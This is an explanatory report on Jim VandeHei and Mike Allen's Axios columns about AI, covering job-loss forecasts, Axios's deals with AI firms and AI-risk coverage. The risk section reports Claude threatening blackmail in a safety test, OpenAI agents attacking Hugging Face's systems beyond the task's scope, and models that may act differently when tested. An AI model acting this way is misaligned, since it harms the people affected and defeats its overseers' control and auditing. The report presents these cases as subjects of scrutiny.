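# Jim VandeHei's "Behind the Curtain" columns on AI

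## Who is Jim VandeHei, and what stake does Axios have in AI?

Jim VandeHei is an American journalist and the chief executive of Axios, a news company he founded with Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz. He and Allen write "Behind the Curtain", a column on politics, business and technology that has often covered artificial intelligence since 2024. They have warned that AI may wipe out office jobs, that its makers do not fully understand it, and that Washington is racing China to build it without preparing the public. VandeHei also has a business interest in AI. Axios relies on AI tools, OpenAI pays to open some of Axios's local newsrooms, and Anthropic has sponsored an Axios event.

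VandeHei, 55 in the summer of 2026, was a political reporter at The Washington Post until 2006, when he and his colleague John Harris left to start Politico with Allen and the media owner Robert Allbritton. According to Issie Lapowsky's Columbia Journalism Review profile, *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026), the founders bet correctly that the internet would reward faster political reporting for insiders. VandeHei, Allen and Schwartz founded Axios in 2016 and launched it the next year, betting that busy people would prefer very short newsletters.

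On August 8, 2022, Cox Enterprises, a family-owned company that began in local newspapers, announced it was buying Axios. The cash deal valued Axios at $525 million, according to people familiar with it (Axios, 2022). The Washington Post's *Axios, valued at $525 million, to be sold to Cox Enterprises* (2022) reports Cox's share as 70 percent, with the founders and employees keeping about 30 percent. Cox invested another $25 million for expansion and took control of the board, while Axios's managers kept control of editorial direction and daily operations. At the time, most of Axios's revenue came from big companies advertising their brands to its readers.

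### The column and its format

"Behind the Curtain" often leads Axios AM, Allen's morning newsletter. AI is only one of its subjects. Axios' author page, *Mike Allen*, lists columns from consecutive days in June 2026 about "America's great political implosion" and "the cost of blind loyalty". Axios has written for professionals from the start, and the AI columns contain plenty of advice for chief executives and members of Congress.

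On his own, VandeHei also writes columns on leadership and, since the spring of 2026, a weekly newsletter for chief executives, first called Axios C-Suite and later Axios CEO. Some of his most repeated lines on AI, such as the one about "career suicide", come from this solo work, not from the column with Allen.

All of it follows Smart Brevity, the Axios house style of short bulleted items with bold labels such as "Why it matters", "Reality check" and "The bottom line". Axios AM opens with a word count and a reading time (2,106 words and eight minutes on June 9, 2026).

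The style changes how an argument runs. Axios' *A white-collar bloodbath* (2025), built on an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opens with the forecast and gives the reasoning much later, as a list. The list says that AI companies keep improving their models, the government says little, and most Americans pay little attention. VandeHei and Allen end each of these items with some version of "this is happening". The forecast depends on the next step, in which employers replace workers en masse and "almost overnight", and VandeHei and Allen put that in the present tense too. A conventional essay would need to explain why this step follows from the earlier ones, but a list can leave the explanation out. They present the opposing case under its own label, "The other side", as a short passage of optimism from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

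Axios also sees a commercial use for the format. Its publisher, Nicholas Johnston, argues that Smart Brevity is the best way for a news outlet to appear in AI answers (Brooker, 2026, *LLM citation mastery*, in the trade publication Press Gazette).

### The AI terms

The columns use a few technical words, and VandeHei (2026) explained several of them in *AI 101* for readers who had never used more than a chatbot.

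A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce language. VandeHei calls it "the engine of AI". People use OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models through ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respectively. During training, a model first learns to imitate how people write. Then, in post-training, the company teaches it to behave more like a person in conversation.

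An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by itself. In VandeHei's example, a chatbot explains how to plan a trip, while an agent compares the flights and hotels, checks the calendar and makes the booking. VandeHei and Allen's 2025 column built a claim about the labor market into its definition, describing an agent as AI that does human work "instantly, indefinitely and exponentially cheaper".

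Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models. VandeHei's list is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though nobody has settled on an exact definition. The September 4 edition of Axios AM, *AI's black box* (Allen, 2026), led with a column in which VandeHei and Allen described AGI as AI "with human-like power". They reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. VandeHei and Allen also use "superhuman" loosely. VandeHei says current models are superhuman at writing code, but a model can be that without being a superintelligence.

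### How VandeHei runs Axios on AI

In his first widely noticed remark on the subject, VandeHei told The New York Times in April 2024 that AI would "eviscerate the weak, the ordinary, the unprepared in media". In the same interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *Axios CEO Believes AI Will 'Eviscerate the Unprepared' Among Media Companies*, he said he planned to respond with more live events, more expensive subscription newsletters, and a $1,000-a-year membership program around star journalists. He said Axios was not profitable at the time because it was investing in new businesses.

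A year later, in Axios' *Wake-up call* (2025), a column he wrote alone, VandeHei urged other business leaders to prepare for what was coming and stop playing it down. He conceded that AI "might never match the hype" but bet that it would come close within 18 months to three years. At Axios, he wrote, every employee had access to ChatGPT. Managers told most staff to spend at least a tenth of the day looking for ways to double their performance by the end of the year, and told some, such as coders, to aim for a tenfold increase. He told a group from finance, legal and talent that anyone not "aggressively experimenting with AI" was committing career suicide.

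Eight days later, in the Amodei column, he and Allen disclosed that before Axios approves a new position, the manager has to explain why AI won't be doing the job. They added in parentheses that Axios stories are "always written and edited by humans".

Axios's chief operating officer, Allison Murphy, has since described the company's use of AI in OpenAI's *How Axios uses AI to help deliver high-impact local journalism* (2026), an interview from March 4. She said that its local newsrooms use AI "across the whole workflow—from story creation to editing to distribution". Reporters paste drafts into a customized version of ChatGPT called the Axiomizer, which suggests sharper headlines and clearer "Why it matters" lines. Another tool suggests links for the daily news roundup, and the reporter chooses which to use.

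Sixteen days later VandeHei wrote to his staff that the company's AI work "falls exclusively outside of the journalism itself". In the same memo, which Axios (2026) published in April, he wrote that every piece of content still needs a human touch. His account and Murphy's agree only if "the journalism" means gathering information and deciding what to publish, but not polishing drafts. AI helps even with some of the information gathering. Lapowsky describes how Robert Sanchez, an Axios reporter in Colorado, had ChatGPT draft a public-records request and then check what the agency sent back. Three files were missing, and he got them by the end of the day.

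The biggest changes have come in engineering. Dan Cox, the chief technology officer, told Axios readers about an engineer who had needed three weeks for a project and a year later finished a similar one in 37 minutes with teams of AI agents. This is a single example, not an average for the department. VandeHei wrote in his March memo that the product, design and technology team was doing twice the work with half the people, compared with two years earlier.

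He later sorted the whole staff into five groups by how much AI skill he expects, in a memo of April 17 also published by Axios (2026). Technical staff must be "exceptionally AI-sophisticated". The second group is a few "super-builders" outside the technical teams who make useful tools, the third is people starting to build small ones, and the fourth is heavy users who build nothing. The last group, "highly informed passive users", probably includes reporters and face-to-face salespeople, who still have to understand AI even though it will never be the bulk of their job.

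Axios staff cannot opt out of using AI. "If you're scared, if you don't like it, we don't care," VandeHei said of his staff on a panel that OpenAI hosted in March 2026. Axios has no union. It laid off 10 percent of its staff some months before its deal with OpenAI, and in 2026 it cut eleven more jobs on the news desk and in the visual and social media departments.

VandeHei makes the same demand of himself. On June 9, VandeHei (2026) described a year of obsessive AI use in *Confessions of an AI lab rat*. He spends one or two hours a day with ChatGPT or Claude, runs several agents on a computer that is always on, and has uploaded all his medical records. He rated AI smarter than 95 percent of people on 95 percent of topics, 95 percent of the time. He would choose it over human doctors for a complicated diagnosis, though he still checks its advice with physicians.

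In the same essay, VandeHei wrote that most companies can't yet deploy AI at scale because of security concerns, poor connections between systems and unsettled questions about what data an agent may see. His own executives have "chief-of-staff" agents but keep running into problems when those agents have to work together. He now thought short-term job losses were overhyped, and he expected Axios to hire more people over time than he would have guessed a year earlier. He was also sleeping less and waking up more anxious, and he doubted this was a coincidence.

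### What he thinks AI will do to journalism

VandeHei is at his most combative in Lapowsky's profile, published on August 13, 2026, where he says he doesn't have "a whole lot of time for people who are AI deniers". The profile also cites his earlier remarks that anyone who finds AI overhyped is "on drugs or just not using it correctly", and that the technology now edits and writes better than anybody who works at Axios. In June, a media reporter at Variety had asked on X whether anyone else was starting to worry about VandeHei, who told Lapowsky, "I'm not delusional."

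That last remark sounds odd from a man whose company promises human-written stories, but it fits a distinction he has drawn since at least 2024 between writing and getting facts that nobody has published. He thinks machines can put words together, but only a reporter can persuade a source to leak. His plan for local news is therefore to automate everything in a local market except the journalist and the journalism, so that a town too small to support a newsroom might support one reporter. Axios first tried the single-reporter model in Boulder, Colorado, and Huntsville, Alabama.

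In *Axios ahead*, VandeHei (2026) extended the argument in October to the whole industry. He assumes that people who follow the news casually will be content with whatever their AI selects, so he expects general news to wither. He also expects serious readers and businesses to pay more for information that a human has verified. He concedes that parts of the thesis rest on his own assumptions. The local plan is also financially unproven. Axios Local has more than two million subscribers but was not profitable as of August 2026. VandeHei told Lapowsky that he would count it "a great success" if each city made money within five years.

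### The money from OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2024 VandeHei told New York Magazine that he disliked "the welfare-state mentality of companies begging OpenAI and Google for money". Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) quoted the remark when Axios made its own deal. VandeHei had been talking to AI companies, and to Altman among others, since late 2023.

On January 15, 2025, Axios and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement for OpenAI to pay for new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. It was the first time OpenAI had funded newsrooms directly. Axios chose the cities, according to CJR. Early in 2026 the companies added nine more local newsletters, bringing the number OpenAI has helped start to thirteen. In *A Different Path on Local News*, an OpenAI newsletter, Cohen put the planned total for Axios Local at 43 communities, with new reporters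 in Colorado, Arizona, Florida and Ohio.

Murphy says the money covers startup costs in each new market, including staff and technology. Axios also gets free credits for OpenAI's business tools and may build its own products with them. In return, ChatGPT can answer users' questions with summaries and quotations from Axios stories, which it attributes and links to, as Axios (2025) reported. OpenAI may also train its models on Axios's free coverage.

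Neither company will disclose the sum, or whether Axios gave up the right to sue OpenAI. VandeHei told Lapowsky that the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. Axios mentions the deal in stories about OpenAI only when they concern media deals, and doesn't mention it in its local job listings. It has reported on allegations that ChatGPT played a role in teenagers' suicides and on OpenAI's court fight with Musk. VandeHei sees the agreement as an ordinary sale, in which someone offers to pay for content and "you say yes" if the price seems fair.

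Other AI companies may join OpenAI in paying for Axios's journalism. In the March memo, VandeHei told staff that Axios was in talks with others about licensing. In October, he announced Axios Direct, a business that sells real-time feeds of Axios's reporting to companies, including those that build their own LLMs.

Anthropic sponsored the Axios AM Live Summit in Washington on June 9, 2026, where federal officials and the city's mayor, Muriel Bowser, discussed how public institutions should adapt to AI and a changing economy. Axios named Anthropic as the sponsor near the top of its write-up, *Our institutions must adapt, government leaders say*, and put the sponsor's segment under a separate heading. In that segment, Brian Peters, Anthropic's head of North American government affairs, called for "urgency" and "oversight" from the Trump administration and Congress. Axios AM led that morning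 with VandeHei's lab-rat essay, in which he named Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the main tools Axios had been testing.

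## What did the columns say about jobs, and what has happened since?

VandeHei and Allen made their best-known claim about jobs in Axios' *A white-collar bloodbath* on May 28, 2025, reporting that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told them AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Eighteen months later, unemployment was 4.0 percent, about the same as when he spoke. In the United States, people in their early twenties have lost ground in the jobs AI does best, but economists still disagree about how much of that AI caused.

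### Amodei's forecast and what VandeHei and Allen added

Amodei used the word "could" and gave no probability. He also described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10 percent a year, and a fifth of people have no job.

VandeHei and Allen went further, claiming without citing anyone that AI "could wipe out tens of millions of jobs in a very short period". They also wrote a list of steps leading to sudden mass replacement and attributed it to "Amodei and others". In their account, employers first stop creating jobs, then stop refilling jobs people leave, and finally replace their existing workers with agents.

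For that to happen, AI has to be able to do whole jobs, not just many of the tasks in them, and employers have to prefer the same output with fewer people to more output with the same people. Better models don't guarantee either condition. On whether AI could do whole jobs, VandeHei and Allen relied mainly on Amodei. They acknowledged that people were mostly using AI to help with work, according to Anthropic's own research, but Amodei expected companies to shift toward replacing workers in "a couple of years or less".

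They relied on private conversations for the second. They had talked to "scores of CEOs" and wrote that every one was working "furiously" on how to displace workers at scale. They named none of the CEOs, though they disclosed Axios's own rule that managers must justify hiring a human. Even if every CEO was candid, this is evidence of what employers want, not of whether the software can deliver it.

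VandeHei and Allen's public evidence was a list of layoffs. Microsoft was cutting 6,000 people, Walmart 1,500 corporate jobs, and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike 500. CrowdStrike was the only company they quoted as naming AI, and it referred vaguely to "a market and technology inflection point". They didn't show that AI had taken over the work of any of the people being laid off.

One column also overstated a remark by Mark Zuckerberg. Meta's chief executive had said that his company would probably have an AI in 2025 that could write code like a "mid-level engineer", and that this would eventually reduce the need for humans. The column turned this into a forecast that mid-level coders would be "unnecessary soon, perhaps in this calendar year". It next reported that Meta had announced a 5 percent cut to its workforce, without giving evidence that the two were connected.

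VandeHei and Allen proposed remedies that were small compared with their forecast. They wanted companies and officials to be frank about which jobs are at risk, workers to learn to use AI as a helper, and Congress to get better briefings. They also wanted a debate about retraining and sharing the wealth, but conceded that none of their proposals would change the outlook they had described.

### How many people is 10 to 20 percent?

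The labor force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, and the unemployment rate is the percentage of those people who don't have a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the US labor force at 170.7 million in October 2026, so Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed people. In November there were 6.9 million, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Reaching Amodei's range would therefore mean another 10 to 27 million people out of work.

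The top of that range is hard to reach through entry-level office jobs alone. Suppose half of those jobs disappear and nobody who loses one finds other work. For that to add 10 million unemployed people, there would have to be 20 million such jobs now, or about one US job in eight, which is conceivable. To add 27 million, there would have to be 54 million, a third of all US jobs. So 20 percent unemployment requires losses well beyond the entry level, either because AI replaces other workers too or because people without wages stop spending and other businesses cut jobs. VandeHei and Allen did write that the effects would be unusually broad, but they didn't work out how losing half of entry-level office jobs would raise unemployment that much.

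VandeHei and Allen's "tens of millions of jobs" is also at the high end. If it means at least 20 million, and those workers stay unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 16 percent. Goldman Sachs's estimate was lower. It estimated in June 2026 that generative AI could displace 15 million US jobs, or over 9 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026).

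### Would a token tax raise trillions?

The only remedy with a figure was Amodei's "token tax". Each time an AI company made money from someone using its model, perhaps 3 percent of that revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it. Amodei noted that this was against his own economic interest. VandeHei and Allen added that the tax "could raise trillions of dollars" if AI advanced as he expected, but they didn't say over how many years.

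Raising $1 trillion in a single year would require AI companies to have revenue of $33.3 trillion ($1 trillion divided by 0.03), roughly the whole of US GDP. Goldman put the growth in US investment in AI hardware since 2022 at $697 billion, or 2.1 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $33 trillion (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Raising $1 trillion over ten years would take revenue of $3.3 trillion a year, a tenth of today's GDP. Raising "trillions" would take at least twice as much.

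This is less absurd in the future Amodei imagines. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year, $33 trillion would be about 6 percent of its total output over a decade. But workers might lose their jobs long before AI revenue got that large. Companies worldwide are spending over $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. If their AI revenue were $1 trillion a year, the tax would bring in $30 billion a year, or less than $1,800 for each of 17 million unemployed people.

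### From jobs to inequality

Axios' *The ever-growing AI inequality gap* (2025), published in October, turned from job losses to inequality. Amodei had raised the issue in May, when he worried that ordinary people would lose their political leverage once the economy no longer needed their labor. VandeHei and Allen argued that AI spending was propping up the economy and the stock market, which enriched investors and AI employees, while everyone else faced higher energy prices and recent college graduates had a harder time finding work. Although they gave no measure of the gap, they expected it to define American politics, and cited both Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, on the risk of a working-class revolt.

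VandeHei and Allen warned about warehouse jobs as well as office jobs. The New York Times had reported that Amazon's board discussed using robots instead of hiring more than 600,000 people as sales grew, and that the company's automation staff thought it could avoid up to 160,000 hires by 2027. Avoided hires would not appear in a count of layoffs. VandeHei and Allen wrote that this "isn't a hypothetical fear", but a few lines later they wrote that robots, superintelligence and paying people not to work "are all hypotheticals right now".

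They were more open about motives here, pointing out that Elon Musk makes robots and so has a reason to hype them. But when they repeated Amodei's forecast, they gave only the top of each range, turning "one to five years" into five years and "10–20 percent" into 20 percent.

### Doubts from economists and from inside Anthropic

Other Axios reporters gave skeptics more space. Two days after the bloodbath column, Axios published *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people*, which reports that many economists expected a milder effect. They pointed out that people had also predicted mass unemployment from personal computers and the internet. Critics said that AI executives had an incentive to exaggerate because they needed to raise enormous sums.

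The same story has two examples of employers who found it harder than they expected to replace people. Klarna, a payments company that had volunteered to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", was hiring more support workers because customers wanted to be able to reach a human. IBM had predicted in 2023 that AI could replace around 8,000 jobs. Two years later, IBM had replaced a couple of hundred and was hiring more programmers and salespeople. However, Oxford Economics found that unemployment among recent graduates was close to 6 percent and rising faster than among other groups.

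The most awkward rebuttal came from Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's own company, Anthropic. In July 2026 he wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market and didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, McCrory reasoned that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, unemployment should be rising faster among people whose tasks Claude often automates, but he found no such difference. He also found no occupation in the Labor Department's catalog in which Claude handles every task, so people still have to direct the work and catch the mistakes.

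McCrory's test leaves out graduates who have never had a job, because official statistics assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. He acknowledged that hiring of young people had softened in the jobs most exposed to AI, and that much larger disruption was possible if AI began to automate innovation.

Amodei's account changed more than once in 2026. In a January essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". On May 5, on stage with JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, he cited the Jevons paradox. Jevons, a 19th-century economist, noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because using it had become cheaper. In Amodei's version, if AI does 90 percent of a job, people spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become ten times as productive.

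If workers become ten times as productive, customers have to want ten times as much of the work for all of them to keep their jobs. If customers want only twice as much, employers need a fifth of the people. Amodei also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption". A month later he argued that the technology might inherently cause lasting job loss, and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

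Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that Amodei softened his tone in May either because the evidence had changed his mind or because talk of a bloodbath had become politically damaging for Anthropic. Neither explanation fits very well with his return to the warning in June, and he may simply be unsure how AI will affect jobs.

Economists' doubts about AI's current effects on jobs don't mean they expect no harm later. In the same month as McCrory's essay, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI's economic effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced the call under the heading "We Must Act Now".

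### The labor market in late 2026

The headline job figures do not show a bloodbath. Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later. Among people with at least a bachelor's degree, the rate was 2.6 percent in October. Professional and business services, the sector that includes law and consulting, added 269,000 jobs in a year.

November's jobs report was weaker than its 4.0 percent unemployment rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the rate fell only because 178,000 people left the labor force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The labor force had shrunk by a million over the year, but even if all of those people were still looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6 percent.

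Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out canceled openings and jobs left unfilled after people leave. It may also include jobs AI didn't replace, because it relies on the reasons companies give. Andy Challenger, whose firm keeps a similar count, pointed out that a company may cut a job to pay for AI whether or not AI can do the work.

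The count isn't climbing steadily either. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. At that pace, it would take more than 75 years to put another 10 million people out of work.

The best evidence for Amodei's side comes from a Stanford paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore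 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent. Young workers are falling behind mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. This is happening mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task rather than to help with it. The pattern resembles the early part of VandeHei and Allen's sequence, in which employers stop opening and refilling jobs, but there is no sign yet of the mass replacement that comes later in that sequence.

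Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. But the gap persists when they leave out technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

Statistics Canada researchers, by contrast, saw "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially cut hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs AI might replace. If AI were the main cause, the second group should have had the larger drop. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs did fall, but Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author, noted that companies may have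 hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

Bank of Canada researchers found that since 2019, unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work, but workers in those occupations have been no more likely than others to lose or leave their jobs. This is closer to the Stanford result, although the period starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

### The years left until May 2030

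Amodei's forecast window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The forecast has failed for the earliest date, since unemployment stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October 2026. It can't be judged yet for the latest date. For unemployment to reach 10 percent by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 250,000 a month from now on. Over the past year, it fell by about 75,000 a month.

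It will be harder to tell whether half of entry-level white-collar jobs have disappeared, because no official statistic counts them. The Stanford gap is the nearest substitute. If it kept widening at the past year's pace, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, which would be terrible for young workers but still short of half. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues decline to predict whether the gap will keep widening, while Amodei has always argued that the pace will pick up.

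VandeHei and Allen reported a consensus that businesses would move to agents "gradually and then suddenly, perhaps next year", meaning 2026. So far the shift has been gradual. Only a quarter of US workplaces use AI for any business function, though adoption is slightly ahead of what companies had predicted.

Timing may also partly explain the calm. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If a recession comes before May 2030, unemployment will rise with or without AI, and it will be even harder to tell how much of the increase is the AI-driven job loss Amodei predicted.

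## What do the columns say about AI's dangers and Washington's readiness?

Since 2024, VandeHei and Allen have made much the same argument about AI's dangers in one column after another:

1. AI companies don't know why their models do what they do.
2. The people running those companies see a real chance of catastrophe.
3. They keep going anyway, because their rivals and China wouldn't stop.
4. Washington neither understands AI nor regulates it.

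The columns are mostly right about the companies' ignorance and the pressure of the race. They reported Amodei's estimate of a civilization-scale disaster as an estimate of human extinction. Their complaint about Washington was largely fair in 2025, but "doing nothing" stopped being accurate in the spring of 2026.

### Do the companies know how their models work?

In Axios' *The scariest AI reality* (June 2025), VandeHei and Allen wrote that AI companies don't know exactly why or how their models work. Engineers write a program like Microsoft Word instruction by instruction, so it does what they designed it to do. But an LLM chooses each word using so many variables that even experts can't say why it chose that one. VandeHei and Allen got part of this explanation from ChatGPT and had a person at OpenAI check it.

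They also had better sources. Altman had admitted that OpenAI hadn't solved interpretability, the problem of working out from a model's internals why it produces what it does. Amodei had called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Anthropic couldn't fully explain why Claude, in a safety test with fictional emails, had threatened to blackmail an engineer over a supposed affair. As a "reality check", VandeHei and Allen cited an Apple paper in which reasoning models failed completely on problems above a certain complexity. But that paper is about how well models reason, and poor reasoning doesn't show that anyone understands how a model works.

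Still, "don't know how they work" is too strong. Engineers know how they built and trained the model, and they can read every number inside it. But they mostly can't use those numbers to explain why the model does what it does.

VandeHei and Allen pointed readers to Anthropic's *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), in which interpretability researchers found millions of patterns inside a version of Claude that matched recognizable concepts. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude started claiming to be the bridge, which showed that the pattern helped produce its answers. But the researchers had found only a small share of the model's concepts, and finding the rest the same way would have taken far more computing than training the model did. A list of concepts also doesn't explain how a model combines them to reach a decision.

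VandeHei and Allen returned to the subject in September 2026, in Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations*. By then every frontier lab had a team working on the problem, and Google DeepMind had released a large set of tools for finding gaps between the reasoning a model writes down and what happens inside it.

Such gaps matter for the column's main example. In July, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Investigators later read one agent's reasoning, in which the agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. In the everyday sense, this explains the agent's behavior only if the written reasoning matches what actually drove it. The investigators also had so much evidence to read that they handed much of the analysis to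 AI agents they considered unreliable.

AI companies reply that people don't need to fully understand a technology to trust it. This is often true. People took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But a capable model, unlike aspirin, might act differently when someone is testing it, which is a better reason to worry than the lack of understanding by itself. Labs mostly judge a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that this kind of auditing was getting "really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

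### What did Amodei mean by 25 percent?

AI researchers use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI destroys humanity or causes a comparable catastrophe. The columns tend to leave out the comparable catastrophes, which are an important part of the definition.

In Axios' *AI's doom or boom* (2024), VandeHei and Allen reported that Amodei saw a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI "could destroy humanity". In Axios' *What if they're right?* (June 2025), they wrote that the makers of AI put the chance that it "wipes away our species" at between 10 and 20 percent, and asked whether readers would get on a plane at those odds.

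Amodei's original estimate covered more than extinction. On the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast in 2023, he gave 10 to 25 percent as the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". He included models going wrong, people or countries misusing them, AI causing conflict between countries, and society failing to cope. A war that most people survived would count, and he didn't say how much of the 10 to 25 percent was extinction. The plane comparison is wrong in the same way, because it treats every bad outcome as one in which everybody dies.

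VandeHei had a chance to clear this up on September 17, 2025, when he interviewed Amodei on stage at the Axios AI+ DC Summit and asked for his p(doom). According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent and "really, really well" at 75. The write-up explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. But Axios's own post about the exchange, which appears in TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, describes VandeHei as asking for the probability that AI "ends in disaster". Those are different questions. Amodei's two numbers also add up to 100, leaving no room for a future that is merely so-so, so he was probably giving a rough impression and not a careful forecast. (Allen, not VandeHei, conducted Axios's 2026 interview with Altman.)

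"The makers of AI" is a loose description of the people who gave odds of a catastrophe. VandeHei and Allen had figures from Amodei, Musk (as high as 20 percent) and Lex Fridman, a podcaster and AI researcher (about 10 percent). Google's Sundar Pichai called the risk "pretty high" but gave no number, and argued that people would rally to prevent a catastrophe as the risk grew. But there was other evidence that insiders were worried, as Axios had counted at least ten people who quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology.

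They had been more careful in a 2024 column. In it, Srinivas Narayanan, an OpenAI vice president, said he didn't know whether the doomers were right. The column also quoted Scott Rosenberg, Axios's own technology editor, warning that people who call AI immensely powerful are putting their work at the center of the universe.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger, an insider, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a news report, not a column, handled the number better than VandeHei and Allen had, because it explained that "doom" covers several kinds of catastrophe and that a researcher's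 10 percent may mostly express uncertainty. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, who put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. So serious researchers do hold the view that VandeHei and Allen attributed to Amodei.

VandeHei and Allen reported Amodei's views more accurately in January 2026, when he gave them an advance copy of his 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The Axios column *Anthropic's warning to the world* describes the danger as "civilization-level damage". Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appearing in the world around 2027. He thought any competent security official would call this a grave threat. He worried about biological attacks, authoritarian governments and the AI companies themselves, which he said could use their products to brainwash their customers. VandeHei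 and Allen included his hedges, such as that AI's rapid progress might not continue, but quoted nobody who disagreed with him.

### The fear of an engineered pathogen

In July 2026, VandeHei and Allen wrote that they privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all name a killer pathogen created with AI's help. Axios' *AI titans' biggest private fear* names none of the people who said this privately, but AI leaders had already expressed the fear publicly. Amodei had written in his essay that biology worried him most, and in June he, Altman and three other AI executives had signed an open letter about AI-derived bioweapons.

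VandeHei and Allen called the scenario plausible but unlikely. Their numbers came from a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 researchers assessed 24 risks from AI. Even with efforts to reduce the risk, the researchers estimated a 12 percent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They gave the same figure for AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm. Without those efforts, they put the chances above 20 percent.

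The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so these figures aren't the odds of a pandemic. A single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, and a large cyberattack might also qualify. Readers also can't add the two 12 percent figures together, because one event could fall into both categories.

The column's policy point holds whatever the exact odds are. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests, but once it releases a model for anyone to download, others can remove the safeguards. VandeHei and Allen concede that the most advanced labs are still much more likely to have the computing power to create something new.

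### Does the race remove the brakes?

In Axios' *When reality shouts* (November 2026), VandeHei and Allen wrote that most leading AI companies would gladly slow down a bit and accept real government oversight if their rivals did too, but that somebody had to force them. They described an industry in which companies keep racing because any that slows down alone loses customers and its lead.

Coxon moved to Anthropic for its reputation on safety, but he similarly concluded that no company could develop advanced AI safely while competing with the others and with China. VandeHei and Allen described him as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, but the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS interview carried by OPB that Coxon had previously spent a few years at OpenAI and helped train some of its most advanced models.

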